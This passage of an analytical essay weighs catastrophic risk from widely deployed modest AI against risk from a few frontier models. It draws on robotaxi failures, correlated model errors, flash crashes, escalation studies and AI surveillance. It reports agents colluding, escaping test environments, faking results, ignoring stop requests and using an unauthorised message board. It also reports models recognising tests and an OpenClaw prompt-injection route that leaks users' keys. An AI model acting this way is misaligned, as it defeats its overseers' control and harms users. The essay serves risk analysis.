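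The financial report example is a long way from general intelligence, and Tomašev and colleagues say their framework concerns a future network, not today's. Passing work between limited agents also introduces errors. If each of 20 hand-offs succeeded 95% of the time and nothing caught the mistakes, the chain would succeed only about 36% of the time. Agents that check each other's work could improve on that, but a difficult project might still need a strong model to coordinate it. In that case most of the network would come from pervasive deployment, and the coordinating model would come from the frontier, perhaps as an open-weight model a few months later.

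A network that can do many tasks also does not necessarily resist correction. Carlsmith's argument concerns systems that make plans and understand how power would help them, and a marketplace of agents might do neither. It could still be very hard to control because no single owner could switch it off, and shutting down part of it might interrupt services that others need.

The proposed remedy is hard to combine with pervasive deployment. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to trade in a market separated from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure, with people checking the agents' outputs before those outputs affect anything outside the market. A government that wants AI agents throughout its factories and public services can't isolate them this way. It could limit what each agent may do and require a person to approve important actions, but it would lose some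 of the savings that made the agents attractive.

Agents can also cause trouble well below the level of AGI. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, describe three ways in which groups of agents fail:

- **Miscoordination:** agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, perhaps because two self-driving cars follow incompatible rules about which should give way.
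- **Conflict:** agents with different goals fail to cooperate, as when rival armed forces' systems escalate a crisis.
- **Collusion:** agents cooperate where people want them to compete.

In July, agents that should have worked separately joined forces, which was something close to collusion. There was also miscoordination, because some agents' activity on Hugging Face's servers blocked other agents' work, and the agents responsible ignored requests to stop.

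Making each agent obey its owner would not prevent all of this. Two obedient agents can still conflict if their owners want incompatible things. Hammond and colleagues also warn of "emergent agency", in which harmless systems combine into a group with abilities or goals that none of them has separately. Developers mostly test agents one at a time, so they would be unlikely to detect such a group before deployment.

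Hammond and colleagues cite an experiment on collusion that used programs far simpler than a language model. In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues let pricing algorithms compete in a simulated market. The programs couldn't communicate, and nobody had told them to cooperate, yet they learned to keep prices high and to punish a seller that undercut the others. With two sellers, they earned on average 85% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would make over ordinary competition. The figure fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

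So quite basic systems can act together in a harmful way that nobody programmed. But the sellers' owners could have switched the programs off at any time, so the programs were still under human control. Collusion also weakened as the number of sellers grew, so more agents do not always mean more danger. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that limited systems can become difficult to control if people deploy enough of them or connect them to important decisions. That is plausible, but neither the pricing experiment nor the July incident demonstrates it for modest systems.

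### The international assessment and what has happened since

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause loss of control but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. It defined loss of control strictly, as AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. It also found that models had become more likely to recognise when they were being tested, which makes it easier for developers to miss a dangerous ability.

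Their assessment deliberately covered only risks that arise at the frontier. It therefore supports the view that even the best models of early 2026 were not capable enough to escape control permanently, but it provides much less evidence about whether large networks of weaker agents are safe.

The attack on Hugging Face came five months later. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which it defines as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

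The February judgement is still right about permanent loss of control, because OpenAI stopped its agents in both July and September. But it now understates the ability to hack into well-protected networks, which would give a system a much better chance of obtaining money, computers and credentials without permission. To stay out of control, the system would also need to keep running after its developer tried to shut it down, and OpenAI's agents still depended on OpenAI's computers.

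### Observations that would favour each side

Researchers could separate capability from access by running the July test on older and open-weight models, with the same weak safeguards and number of agents. If those models stayed inside their test environments, or got out and achieved little, the first view would be stronger. If one of them managed a similar attack, frontier models would merely have been the first to pose the danger. OpenAI expects many outside models, including open ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon.

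The first view would also gain support if a very capable model with few permissions kept running against its developer's wishes. That would mean limiting a model's access could not make up for its capability. Conversely, if frontier laboratories tightened access and incidents there became rare even as their models improved, the danger would look more manageable than Hendrycks and colleagues suggest.

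The strongest evidence for the mass-deployment view would be a group of modest agents together causing harm that none could cause alone, with no frontier model coordinating them. It would also help to know whether incidents increase when organisations give agents more permissions without changing the model. Years of wide deployment in which staff quickly reversed every failure would count against this view.

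A failed shutdown outside a laboratory would also be informative. Suppose a power company knew its agents were misbehaving but kept them running because it no longer had enough engineers to operate the grid without them. A working off switch would be of little use to the company, even if the agents did not resist being shut down.

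## Accidents from many deployed systems and from a few powerful ones

An AI system can do serious damage even when its operator can switch it off. For example, a self-driving car stops in the wrong place or an agent deletes the wrong files, and someone fixes the problem afterwards. With pervasive deployment, such accidents can happen in more places and in more ways.

The number of deployed systems is a poor measure of danger, because expected harm also depends on how often each system fails, how much damage a failure does and how well people did the job before. One program that controls a dam is more dangerous than a million spelling checkers. Expected harm also depends on whether systems fail separately or together, since a city can cope with small breakdowns spread over many days much more easily than with the same number all at once.

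### A fleet of 10,000 vehicles

Suppose a country has 10,000 driverless vehicles, each with a 0.001 probability of stopping in the road on any given day. These figures and the costs below are invented for illustration. On average, ten vehicles would stop each day. If the failures are independent, the daily total would typically differ from that average by about 3 (the standard deviation, √(10,000 × 0.001 × 0.999)). Almost every day would have between 3 and 20 stops, and cities could keep enough tow trucks for that.

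If one shared fault, such as a failed server, causes all the stops, then no vehicles stop on 999 days out of 1,000, and all 10,000 stop on the other day. The average is still ten stops a day, but the standard deviation is about 316. The chance of at least one total stop within a year is 1 − 0.999³⁶⁵, or about 31%.

Real fleets are somewhere in between. If n vehicles each fail with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between the failures of any two of them, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) is:

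n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

In this fleet, a correlation of 0.01 raises the standard deviation from about 3 to about 32. Engineers who tested vehicles one at a time would not detect the correlation.

If each stop costs $10,000, the fleet's failures cost an average of $36.5 million a year, whether they come singly or together. A frontier accident that did $100 billion of damage would have the same expected yearly cost if its odds were about 1 in 2,740 a year. Its expected cost would be about 27 times the fleet's at odds of 1 in 100, and less than 3% of the fleet's at 1 in 100,000. The break-even odds also depend on the other assumptions. If 10,000 vehicles stopped at once, they might block ambulances and make each stop ten times as expensive, which would raise the break-even odds to about 1 in 274.

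Nobody has measured the probability of such a frontier accident, and nobody can learn it from experience soon. Four years without one, roughly the time since ChatGPT appeared, would rule out only probabilities above about 53% a year at 95% confidence. Ruling out a probability of 1 in 2,740 a year would take about 8,200 years without an accident, and the models would have to stay the same throughout. Any judgment about which side is riskier therefore depends mostly on a guess about the probability of a frontier accident.

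### The Wuhan breakdown

Something close to the shared-fault case happened in Wuhan on the evening of 31 March 2026, when about a hundred robotaxis stopped on the city's roads at around the same time. They were run by Apollo Go, the driverless taxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu. According to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026), police began receiving calls at 8:57 p.m. and later said that nobody was hurt and that they suspected a system failure. *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026) reports that cars stalled on overpasses and elevated roads and that some passengers were stuck for up to two hours.

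iFeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), published a hundred days later, says the cars stopped where they were because they lost their connection to Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered a built-in safety rule. It also reports several rear-end collisions and says the emergency buttons in the cars brought no useful help. This explanation is unofficial, and in late July The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026) reported that neither Baidu nor the government had disclosed details of the cause.

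If iFeng's account is right, the cars did what their designers intended. Stopping is sensible for one car that has lost contact, so testing a single car might not have revealed a problem, but it is dangerous for a hundred cars to stop on main roads at once.

Bloomberg reported on 29 April that the authorities had responded by halting new permits across the industry, so companies could not add cars, start pilot projects or enter more cities. Reuters could not immediately verify the report (Parashuraman, 2026, *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage, Bloomberg News reports*). According to The Star, an industry-wide review ended in late June and permits gradually resumed. iFeng reported that by 3 August people could again order Apollo Go cars in three districts of Wuhan.

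In August the industry ministry announced a mandatory safety standard for highly automated vehicles. Manufacturers will have to run simulations, closed-course tests and road trials before deployment, according to Zhang (2026), in *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles*. A version completed in June also required cars to handle a lost connection without remote help. AI Plus sets no comparable test for AI in general. The vehicle standard takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to People's Daily Online's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026). That is 15 months after the breakdown.

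The Apollo Go failure in Wuhan is good evidence that modest systems can fail together, but weak evidence that such failures are catastrophic. The city could do without the service for four months because people had other ways to travel, whereas a hospital could not function that long without its patient records.

### Waymo's crash record and recalls

Deployment can also prevent accidents, and the best evidence comes from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance. It estimates a 95% reduction in crashes with serious injuries or deaths, or about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58.

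Independent research also found a reduction, though a smaller one for a broader class of crashes. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by the American road safety institute IIHS, covered about 50 million earlier miles and found 68% fewer crashes of the kind drivers normally report to the police. The reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin the crash rate was 4% higher than for human drivers, although Waymo had driven relatively little there.

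The number of AI systems on the road can rise while the number of people hurt falls, because a robotaxi could fail through a software fault, but it also replaces a human driver who might be tired or drunk.

A fleet can have a low average crash rate even when all its cars make the same mistakes. In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars because their software had repeatedly missed ramp closures and construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. The problem came back, with eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. The next day, a Waymo car drove onto the shoulder trying to overtake police who were holding back traffic.

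California then barred the cars from its freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard". Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide for the second time in 2026, according to Sataua (2026), *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. It also filed two recalls on one day, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. One concerned how the cars handle closed lanes, and the other how they respond to police directing traffic by hand. Waymo said the closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries, but at the end of November it was still working on a permanent fix. Waymo's favourable crash comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets, not the freeways where these incidents happened.

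When cars share software, one good update can correct thousands of them. Waymo finished updating how its cars respond to hand signals two weeks before announcing the recall. But an update can also fail in every car that receives it. Federal investigators are examining whether a late-2025 update failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses with flashing lights. Most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the fix, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

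Cars can also fail together because of an outside event. When a power cut in December 2025 knocked out traffic signals across San Francisco, Waymo's fleet of 800 to 1,000 cars blocked roads and obstructed emergency vehicles, Gioino reports. Statistics on individual crashes would miss most of the harm from such an event, and they are also scarce. IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because no other company disclosed how far its driverless cars had travelled.

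### The OpenClaw craze

Waymo owns its cars and can take them all off the freeway in a day, but nobody has that kind of control over OpenClaw, a free program that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released in November 2025. It turns an AI model into an agent that can read files, send email and run other programs on the user's computer. *'Raise a lobster'* (Gordon, 2026) reports that in March 2026 nearly 1,000 people queued outside the headquarters of the technology company Tencent in Shenzhen to have engineers install it on their laptops.

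China's computer emergency response agency warned on 10 March that OpenClaw's default security settings were weak, according to *Chinese Regulator Flags Security Risks Posed by OpenClaw* (Liao and Chen, 2026). An attacker could hide instructions in a web page to make OpenClaw leak the keys to a user's systems. OpenClaw could also misinterpret a request and delete important email, and some plug-ins could steal passwords. Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* reports that the central government also warned state companies and agencies that week not to install the program on office computers.

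Meanwhile, local governments were subsidising OpenClaw projects. A technology zone in Hefei offered them up to 10 million yuan ($1.4 million) in computing vouchers, and Wuxi offered up to 5 million yuan for breakthroughs in robotics and industry. This fits Singer's account of how local governments carried out Internet Plus. Kendra Schaefer, of the consultancy Trivium China, said that Chinese regulators usually respond very quickly but that people were adopting agents even faster.

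The reported harms were mostly small, such as deleted email, leaked financial data and a credit card that thieves charged nearly to its limit. But OpenClaw shows why the variety of deployments matters as well as their number. Every user connects the agent to a different set of accounts and tools, so no developer can test all the combinations.

It also exposes a weakness in the vehicle example, which treats faults as chance events. An attacker looks for a flaw that many copies share and can exploit it in all of them on the same day. OpenClaw users can choose different AI models, but any flaw in the program's default settings will affect everyone who keeps those settings.

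### When different models make the same mistakes

Sharing a model can cause harm even if nothing breaks and nobody attacks it. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that hire from the same pool of candidates. Each can rank them with its own staff or with a more accurate algorithm that both firms share. Each firm may do better by adopting the algorithm, yet when both adopt it, their hires can be worse on average than if both had relied on staff. This is because the firm that chooses second picks from the same ranking, with the same mistakes. Separate staff would make different mistakes, so the second firm might spot a good candidate whom the first had overlooked.

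That is mathematically possible, but it doesn't show how often real firms are in this position. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI models make the same mistakes by comparing more than 350 of them. On one set of test results, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, wrong answers chosen at random would match a third of the time.

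Models from the same developer tended to make similar errors, but so did larger and more accurate models from different developers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. A company that uses one model to check another may therefore catch fewer errors than it expects.

Given these findings, the three to five general-purpose models that China plans to use across manufacturing may be less diverse than one would expect from their number. Copying could make the problem worse. Gordon notes that in February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of trying to extract knowledge from its Claude model. If developers train cheap models on a frontier model's answers, its flaws could end up in factories that have never used it.

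Matching errors on test questions don't prove that systems will fail together, because that also takes a common trigger, such as an update, an outage or an attack. In July 2024, a faulty update to ordinary software from the security company CrowdStrike caused one of the largest correlated failures on record. It crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, which grounded flights and made hospitals postpone operations. Parametrix, which insures against outages, estimated that the failure cost the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, about $5.4 billion. That is roughly a twentieth of the cost of the imagined frontier accident.

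### Complex and tightly coupled systems

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed a theory of why some systems turn small faults into disasters, starting from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Pumps that supplied cooling water had stopped, and closed valves blocked the backup supply. A relief valve then stuck open, but a control panel light made it seem shut. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted.

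In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in the long run in systems with two properties. One is complex interaction, in which parts affect each other in ways that designers didn't plan and operators can't quickly see. The other is tight coupling, in which steps follow each other so fast and with so little slack that people have no time to intervene. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they come from the nature of the system, even if they are rare.

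Adding safety devices may not help, since each one adds new interactions. The stopping rule in Wuhan's robotaxis may be an example. Management is also difficult, because complexity requires people on the spot to be free to improvise, while tight coupling requires them to follow strict central procedures.

The theory implies that where an AI system is used matters more than how many systems there are. A diagnostic tool in a clinic is loosely coupled, because a doctor usually has time to get a second opinion. Software that balances a power grid is tightly coupled. A country could put AI in thousands of schools and offices with little risk of the kind of accident Perrow describes, but making them all depend on one cloud service would create that risk. Frontier laboratories can also face this risk, as OpenAI found when its test agents began cooperating through an unauthorised message board.

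Other researchers thought Perrow was too pessimistic. Todd La Porte and colleagues at Berkeley studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which are complex and tightly coupled but have few serious accidents. They attributed this record to constant training, backups and a culture in which junior staff can halt an operation. These take years to build, so a clinic that installed its first AI agent last month doesn't have them.

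In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories using the record of American nuclear weapons, and found many near misses. On 28 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile launch from Cuba because someone was running a tape that simulated an attack just as a satellite came over the horizon. Sagan thought the near misses favoured Perrow's theory, although none led to an accidental nuclear war. The theory can identify dangerous arrangements, but it gives no accident rate, so it can't supply the probability missing from the vehicle example.

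### From trading programs to automated war

Simple programs can quickly amplify each other's actions, as happened in financial markets on 6 May 2010. That day a mutual fund company used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. According to the American regulators who investigated, the program set its pace by the volume of recent trading and ignored price. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. That raised the volume, so the fund's program sold even faster. In one 14-second period the high-speed programs traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

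An automatic safeguard then paused trading in the futures for five seconds, and buyers returned and the futures began to recover. But the fall had already spread to individual shares, and over the next few minutes some sold for a penny. Most share prices had recovered within about 15 minutes of the pause, and the exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades. No sophisticated AI system was involved, and the fund's program did not malfunction.

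The flash crash did little lasting damage because exchanges could pause the market and reverse trades. Opposing armed forces have no shared authority that can halt or reverse their actions, which is why Brundage's "flash war" is much more dangerous. For example, one side's drones might mistake a patrol for an attack and fire. The other side's defences would fire back within seconds, and an automated cyberattack would disable the first side's radar. By the time commanders understood what was happening, the damage would be done and the first side could no longer see whether a larger strike was coming.

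Some evidence supports parts of this sequence. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British jet and a US Navy jet by mistake, killing three people. The Patriot system was highly automated and its crews had little time to question it. In a RAND war game published in 2020, the speed of autonomous weapons led to escalation that the players had not intended.

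In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues put language models in charge of eight imaginary countries. All five models they tried tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Those models are now old, and the simulation had no human commanders who could overrule them. The evidence suggests that automated escalation is possible but does not show how likely it is.

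In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement covers only that decision, so automated systems could still create a crisis that persuades a frightened leader to order a strike.

This route to catastrophe requires rivals that both let machines make fast military decisions, not a frontier model or AI in every clinic and factory. A government could therefore deploy AI throughout its civilian economy and still avoid it. But extending that deployment to weapons would greatly raise the expected cost of accidents. Suppose the 10,000 taxis in the earlier example were instead armed drones with the same failure rate, and one failure in a million, another figure nobody has measured, started a war that did $10 trillion of damage. The expected cost would be $36.5 billion a year, a thousand times that of the taxis.

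## Surveillance and the entrenchment of governments

Surveillance can do harm even when every AI system works as its operator intended. A government that can identify and track its opponents becomes harder to remove, even if it governs badly. The danger comes mainly from concentrated frontier capability if this tracking requires a frontier model, but mainly from pervasive deployment if it requires only cameras, good records and cheap face-recognition software.

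Governments could watch their citizens closely long before AI, but they needed a lot of people to do it. In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff and more than 170,000 informants in a country of roughly 16 million. The communist government still lost power within months. Thorough surveillance doesn't always save a regime, so the claim that AI entrenches governments needs separate evidence. The best evidence comes from Chinese police purchases.

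### Facial recognition and unrest in China

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested whether facial recognition helps Chinese local governments suppress unrest. They searched nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for purchases from 7,837 companies that make the technology, and found 28,023 contracts with police and other security agencies. In one, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that would cover at least 30 million people. To measure unrest, they used a database of events extracted from news reports, which listed 9,267 local protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020.

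Police bought more facial recognition after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (an administrative area between a province and a county) was one standard deviation higher, purchases in the next quarter were about 0.2 standard deviations higher. Purchases had barely risen before the unrest, so the police seem to have been reacting to it.

A local economic shock or some other factor might have caused both the unrest and the purchases. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects whether people protest but gives police no obvious reason to buy software. They ran a statistical program on 18 weather measures to find the combinations that best predicted unrest. One was thunder on days when there was unrest elsewhere in China. When they counted only the unrest that these combinations predicted, the estimated effect on purchases grew to a little under 0.4 standard deviations.

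It is harder to tell whether the software worked. Police bought more of it where they had seen unrest, so a simple comparison could make facial recognition appear to cause protests. Beraja and colleagues instead asked whether weather that favours unrest had less effect where police already owned more of the technology. The table shows what happened when a prefecture had one standard deviation more of each.

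| What the local government had already bought | Effect of weather that favours unrest |
| --- | --- |
| Facial recognition for the police | About a quarter smaller |
| Facial recognition and high-resolution cameras for the police | About half as large |
| Cameras alone | No clear change |
| Facial recognition for other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools | No clear change |

The result for cameras alone suggests that the recognition software produced the effect. A city with thousands of cameras records far more video than its officers can watch. Police forces that bought the software also hired fewer people a year later, and a larger share of the recruits worked at desks. That fits Kulveit and colleagues' argument that a state with AI depends less on people who might refuse its orders.

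Although the weather is close to random, purchases of facial recognition were not, so prefectures that bought more might have been better at suppressing unrest for other reasons. Beraja and colleagues checked several, including past unrest, police hiring and local politicians' chances of promotion, and none explained the result. The size of the effect is less certain. The main estimate is statistically significant at the usual 5% level in two of its four versions, and only at the 10% level in the other two.

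The contracts also benefited suppliers. Companies that won their first police contract after a period of unrest released about ten more software products over the next two years than they otherwise would have, nearly 50% more. About five of these were for commercial customers. The companies had not been growing unusually fast before they won the contracts, and police contracts led to more new software than contracts with other agencies in places with similar unrest. This is likely partly because police gave suppliers access to huge amounts of video and other data for training. Winning such a contract also roughly tripled a company's chance of starting to export, though exporters remained rare.

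Unrest therefore led to purchases, which led to better software, which in turn reduced unrest. Beraja and colleagues call the software "frontier innovation", by which they mean new products in a specialised field. None of it was a frontier model, and all the purchases came before ChatGPT, so modest AI was enough to reduce unrest.

The study doesn't show that facial recognition keeps the Communist Party in power. The Party ruled every prefecture throughout, so the data include no change of regime. They also cover only local events, which are very different from a national crisis that split the army or the leadership. Fewer protests could hurt the government in the long run if officials no longer learn what people are angry about. Beraja and colleagues say they do not think China's political stability comes mainly from AI.

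### Sales to other governments

If surveillance AI helps one government, others may want it. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) found 1,636 international sales of the technology between 2008 and 2021. Chinese companies made 250 of them and American companies 215. Chinese sales were split almost evenly between mature democracies and less democratic countries, while American sales went mostly to mature democracies.

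Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy surveillance AI from China in years when they had more unrest. The pattern did not appear in mature democracies, or in sales of American surveillance AI or of other advanced Chinese technology. But less democratic governments did buy more Chinese weapons in those years.

Elections became less free and fair in autocracies and weak democracies that bought more Chinese surveillance AI during unrest. Beraja and colleagues think the software probably did not cause this. A government that has decided to tighten control may buy cameras, harass the opposition and pressure the media at the same time. Purchases from American companies were associated with a similar but less certain decline, which suggests the buyer's intentions matter more than where the software came from.

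The study's closest measure of regime survival is a count of countries that became consolidated democracies. Only 1 of the 21 countries that imported more AI during unrest made that transition, compared with 5 of the 23 that imported less. Those numbers are too small to prove much. If the six transitions had been spread at random among the 44 countries, the group that imported more would have had one or none about 11% of the time.

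The number of sales is also only a rough guide to repression. The data include a German company's security system for the bridge between Hong Kong and Macau, which has little in common with a system for finding protesters.

### What language models add

Police can use facial recognition to identify who was in a square, but not to learn what people are saying to each other. Until recently, governments that wanted to know this had to search for forbidden words, which are easy to avoid, or employ people to read messages. A language model can recognise a complaint about corruption that contains no forbidden word, and it can read far more than any staff could.

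Suppose a government wants to check 100 million messages a day. If one person can read 2,000, the job takes 50,000 readers. If a model screens every message first and flags one in a thousand, 50 people can read the flagged messages. At 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) per message and $0.10 per million tokens, a price that some small models had reached by 2025, the model would cost about $1,000 a day. The volumes are invented, but a state could easily afford even a hundred times that cost.

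The model would also make mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one innocent message in a thousand, it would produce almost 100,000 false alarms a day. That would be a serious problem for a police force that had to justify each investigation to a judge, but it might not bother a government that mainly wanted people to be afraid.

Chinese organisations appear to be building such systems. In March 2025 the news site TechCrunch described a leaked dataset of 133,000 examples for teaching a language model to flag sensitive content. The examples covered military matters and Taiwan, but also pollution, labour disputes and a complaint about police who extorted money from businesses. The leak did not establish who had built the dataset. In December 2025 the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank partly funded by Australia's defence department, reported that China was using AI in policing, courts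 and prisons as well as in censorship. It also found that the government was supporting language models for Uyghur, Tibetan and other minority languages, which would help it monitor people whose conversations few officials can read.

In October 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned Chinese ChatGPT users who were apparently linked to government bodies. Some had asked for help with plans to monitor social media, and one had wanted to design a system for tracking the movements of Uyghurs. The requests show what some officials want but don't establish that they have built it. In February 2026 OpenAI described another banned user, linked to Chinese law enforcement, who had kept notes on a campaign to intimidate critics abroad. The campaign seemed to involve hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, so AI had not yet removed the need for people.

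*AI-tocracy* measured whether facial recognition reduces unrest, but none of these studies does so for language models. They show only that the technology is in use or planned, which is weaker evidence of entrenchment.

Modest models can sort messages, but stronger ones may help with harder tasks, such as working out who wrote an anonymous post. In February 2026 Simon Lermen and colleagues used language models to match pseudonymous online accounts to the same person's other profiles. In their best result, the models found 68% of the matches, and nine in ten of the matches they proposed were correct. The best older method found almost none. Because cheap models trail the frontier by only a short time, a police force that can't do this with one today may be able to within a year or so. The risk from surveillance therefore depends on both frontier development, which affects what surveillance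 can do, and deployment, which affects how many people it reaches.

### Surveillance data in the United States

American agencies also have enormous amounts of data, much of which they buy. The ACLU and CDT, which campaign for civil liberties and digital rights, describe this practice in a long brief included in *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026). Phone apps collect people's locations and sell them to brokers, who resell them. One broker that supplied the US military got its data from a Muslim prayer app and dating apps, among others. The Defense Intelligence Agency has bought location data from phones in the United States, and its analysts need only internal approval to search it. Other parts of the Pentagon have bought records that can reveal which websites people visit.

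The ACLU and CDT argue that AI makes such data much more revealing. A location file might contain thousands of phones but no names. Software can link each phone to a home and a workplace, attach a name, and add the person's social media posts and browsing records. Work that once took dozens of analysts weeks or months could take moments. Customs and Border Protection already uses a program to identify drivers with "suspicious" travel patterns so that agents can stop and search them. The State Department uses AI to search social media for people it suspects of sympathising with terrorists.

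The brief supports one side in a lawsuit, and it offers more evidence that agencies hold the data than evidence that AI has led to widespread abuse. But the data and the tools would be dangerous in the hands of a government that wanted to punish its critics. China's advantage in surveillance comes less from better AI than from weaker limits on what officials may do with it. A public fight over the strength of the American limits broke out in 2026.

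### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the Pentagon under contracts that banned their use for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the later court opinion, Hegseth met Dario Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to agree, and Anthropic refused on 26 February.

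The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for companies whose products could expose the government to dangers such as spying or sabotage. It cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, began removing Claude from its systems and barred its other contractors from subcontracting to Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

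Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* quotes Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell as saying that the Pentagon had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal. But the two sides may not have meant the same thing by surveillance. The ACLU and CDT point out that agencies consider it lawful to buy Americans' data in bulk. Under that interpretation, a contract that allows any lawful use would let the Pentagon run Claude on that data, and Parnell could still say that the Pentagon was obeying the law.

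Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had used two different laws against it. The results so far conflict.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 27 March | Federal district court, California | Blocks the government's measures while the case continues |
| 8 April | Federal appeals court, Washington | Refuses to suspend the other designation |
| 27 August | Federal district court, California | Rules that the government unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech |
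| 25 September | Federal appeals court, Washington | Upholds the other designation, 2–1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government's behaviour did not fit a real fear of sabotage. Officials had kept negotiating with Anthropic after calling it a risk, and were still discussing the use of its newer model, Mythos. In Washington, the appeals court majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*) and held that weighing the risks of new technology was part of Hegseth's job. Judge Karen Henderson dissented over whether the law's definition of a supply-chain risk covered Anthropic.

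On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November. Neither court has decided what surveillance the Pentagon may carry out with AI.

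It is reasonable to argue that Anthropic should not decide either. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, supported the government in the Washington case. Its senior fellow Joel Thayer accepted that courts must be able to review national security claims. But he argued that a company embedded in military systems can't keep a "private veto" over lawful operations, because elected leaders, unlike companies, are accountable to the public. However, the public can hold officials accountable only for surveillance it knows about.

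The dispute supports arguments both for and against concentrating frontier capability. When only a few companies make the best models, one company's refusal can at least delay a government and start a public argument. But the government also has fewer companies to pressure. If one refuses, it could turn to another supplier or use an open-weight model, whose developer can't stop it. As capable models spread, any one supplier's conditions will restrain the police less.

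### Institutions and watchdogs

One reason to doubt that AI entrenches governments is that the same software seems to have different effects in different countries. Beraja and colleagues found no clear decline in the quality of elections when mature democracies imported Chinese surveillance AI. Courts, a free press and competitive elections may therefore matter more than the number of cameras. The Anthropic case partly supports this, because the company defied the Pentagon, sued it and won in one court, which would be very hard to imagine in China.

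The reply is weaker for countries whose institutions are already fragile, because surveillance can help a government weaken them further. A judge or journalist who knows that officials can read years of private messages has a reason to be careful. A country can also hold fair elections and still have a surveillance problem, since police could harass a small minority for years without changing a national result. A law written when agencies had to follow people one at a time may not restrain an agency that can buy everyone's location data.

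Another reply is that AI also helps citizens. Beraja and colleagues note that earlier studies found that social media and better communications helped protest movements in many countries. Their own work shows how AI can help people monitor a government. They used machine learning to sort thousands of software registrations and, for the export study, language software to search more than 15,000 documents for sales. Journalists can do similar work with leaked files or police contracts, and wide access to cheap models makes that easier.

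However, access to AI is more useful to the side that also has better access to the relevant systems or data. In computer security, that side is the defenders, but in surveillance it is the government. A citizen may be able to run the same model as the police, but not on the police's camera footage, phone records or tax files.

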